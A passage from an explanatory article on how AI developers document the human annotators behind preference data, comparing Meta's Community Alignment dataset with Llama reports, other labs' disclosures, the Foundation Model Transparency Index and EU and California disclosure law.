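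| Filtering of labels after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% | No |

If the checklist worked, reporting of the details it covers should have improved more than reporting of the others. Reporting of guidelines doubled, as expected, and the two details at the bottom of the table hardly improved or got worse. But reporting of training and the number of annotators also rose sharply. Meanwhile, the share of tasks that relied on crowdworkers fell from 47% to 25%, and authors may see less need to filter labels from people they know. The checklist may have helped with particular details, especially guidelines, but these figures can't establish that.

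### Two standards at one company

Meta has published one of the best-documented preference datasets, Community Alignment, but also a series of model reports that disclose little about annotators. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how they collected the dataset. *Decoding Alignment* searched the public documents on Meta's Llama models for answers to ten questions about human feedback. The questions did not cover annotators' pay or disagreement, so the table does not show whether Meta reported either for Llama.

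| Detail | Community Alignment | Llama 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3,603 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, hired through a data-labelling platform | No number; the Llama 4 document mentions "vendors" |
| Screening and training | Ten practice tasks, attention tests and audits of written reasons | Several tests for Llama 2, perhaps only for people who wrote example answers; nothing for later models |
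| Instructions | Full text | For Llama 2, a description of the task and the answer scale |
| Pay | $28–90 an hour, depending on education and country | Not examined |
| Demographics | Age, gender, ethnicity and education for each country | None |
| Amount of data | 233,319 comparisons | About 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2; no figure for later models |
| Disagreement | Individual judgments, with at least ten annotators on 2,582 prompts | Not examined |
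| Data released | Yes | No |

The details in the left-hand column help readers interpret the data. Annotators were instructed to rely "solely on your own opinion" and to ignore what the company might value. This makes the task descriptive, so a split vote is evidence of differing tastes. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to write their reasons in English even when they judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that the data may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English.

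The researchers also report problems with recruitment. The vendor received demographic targets and could usually invite suitable people, but many of them didn't do the work. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, so their annotations were often late or incomplete. The researchers ran a second round of collection to recruit more people from under-represented groups, and identified a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not also balance it by education, and advise readers not to treat it as fully representative.

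Half the annotators completed 26 conversations or fewer, while the busiest completed 249. Since a conversation had at most four turns, the busiest annotator contributed no more than 996 of the 233,319 comparisons, or 0.4%. The effective number of annotators is therefore at least 234 (233,319 divided by 996) and probably far higher. No small group dominates this dataset the way five contractors dominated WebGPT's.

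Even this account has gaps. A third of the annotators were in India, but the pay range covers five countries and several levels of education, so readers can't tell what an Indian annotator without a degree earned. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people for failing repeated checks, but don't make clear whether the total of 3,603 annotators includes them. In either case, the share removed was between 9% and 10%. Some of those removed had copied their explanations or appeared to have written them with AI.

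The comparison with Llama isn't entirely fair. Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment for other researchers, while Meta collected the Llama data for its own use, and the set for Llama 2 alone was six times as large. Still, a company can describe its annotators without releasing their judgments, and Meta has already described those who worked on Community Alignment.

### What other developers disclose

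*Decoding Alignment* also covers OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, and Alibaba's Qwen. Its author graded each company's answers from 0 (nothing) to 4 (complete). Only the GPT, Claude and Llama projects supplied high-quality information, and they did so in their early work. The grades are one reader's judgment. They were last updated in September 2025, so they don't cover the companies' current models.

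OpenAI's documents since InstructGPT contain almost nothing about annotators. For GPT-4, the company briefly described the same process and mentioned new comparisons without saying how many. The GPT-5 documentation from August 2025 has no information about whether anyone judged the model's responses or who did.

In its 2022 paper on its early assistant, Anthropic identified the annotators as American workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, gave their demographics, and said it had not selected them for agreement. The company also released about 160,000 comparisons, and Claude is the only one of the six projects whose developer has published its preference data. In its reports for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic instead states briefly that several "data work platforms" manage the workers. It lists the workers' tasks, including choosing between outputs and trying to provoke unsafe ones, but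 not their number, location or instructions.

Google's first Gemini report stated that all data collection met the company's best practices, which it had based on Partnership on AI's guidelines. The report gives no pay rate or description of the work, so readers can't check this. The Gemma reports add only that human raters supplied preferences. Alibaba's Qwen 2 report says that annotators ranked responses but doesn't say who they were.

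*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader measure of disclosure, gives a similar result but less information about annotators. It scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, and the average was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Three indicators concern data that people created for the model: the main sources, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and legal protections.

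Only three of the 100 indicators concern annotators, so a company could disclose nothing about them and still score 97. Those three indicators cover only the five largest sources of human-generated data by volume, which might not include preference comparisons. No indicator covers annotators' demographics or disagreements. A company's total score is therefore a poor guide to how well it documents its preference data.

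The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this exaggerates the decline. Four companies joined the index in 2025 with low scores, and the other nine averaged about 49. The researchers also replaced many indicators and made some stricter. Better evidence of a decline is that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

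*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) lists data labour among the areas where most developers remained opaque, even though transparency was better that year. Some companies improved their data labour scores, but Wan and colleagues explain that several did so by clarifying that they had used no human labour.

### Why developers disclose so little

Companies rarely explain why they leave details out. OpenAI did in its 2023 GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety as reasons to withhold technical details, including how it built its datasets. *Decoding Alignment* speculates about other reasons: developers' attention may have shifted to reasoning and agents, their methods for collecting feedback may not have changed much, and they may now rely more on AI feedback.

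Companies have a better competitive reason to withhold detailed instructions than to withhold facts about their annotators. A rival would probably gain little from knowing that a company's annotators were mostly under 35 or earned $20 an hour, and may already know, since rivals often hire through the same vendors. Safety is also a weak reason to withhold how many people judged the responses.

If a company's methods haven't changed, it can say so in one sentence. When a new report doesn't mention the methods, readers can't tell whether the company still uses the old process, has improved it or has dropped it.

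As AI feedback grows, developers have good reason to write less about annotators, but they should still report whether they used any. Even the sentence "We used no new human preference data" would tell readers a great deal. The Claude 4 report lists choosing between outputs among the tasks of human workers, so people were still part of the process in 2025. If a company uses an AI judge because its judgments agree with people's, readers also need to know who those people were.

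Wan and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the index. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may insist on knowing where a model came from. The three companies may also have less to hide or simpler data to describe.

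*Decoding Alignment* argues that this lack of reporting also causes problems unrelated to interpreting labels, because it hides the annotators' contribution and makes it harder to hold companies responsible for annotators' working conditions. A published pay rate would partly address these problems, but a vague promise of good practice would not.

### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's law on training data makes developers tell the public who their annotators were, what instructions they received, how much they earned or how often they disagreed.

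Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they obtained, selected and cleaned their data. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. But this information is for regulators who request it. The training data summary that developers must publish covers where the data came from, not the people who labelled them.

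The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their technical documentation must describe "labelling procedures" where relevant. A thorough developer might include the full instructions and the rules for settling disagreements, but the Act doesn't list these details. This documentation is also for the authorities.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, whether they bought or licensed it, and any cleaning or processing. For labelled data, they must also give the types of label. A developer could meet the label requirement by stating that its data include pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, without saying anything about the people who marked them.
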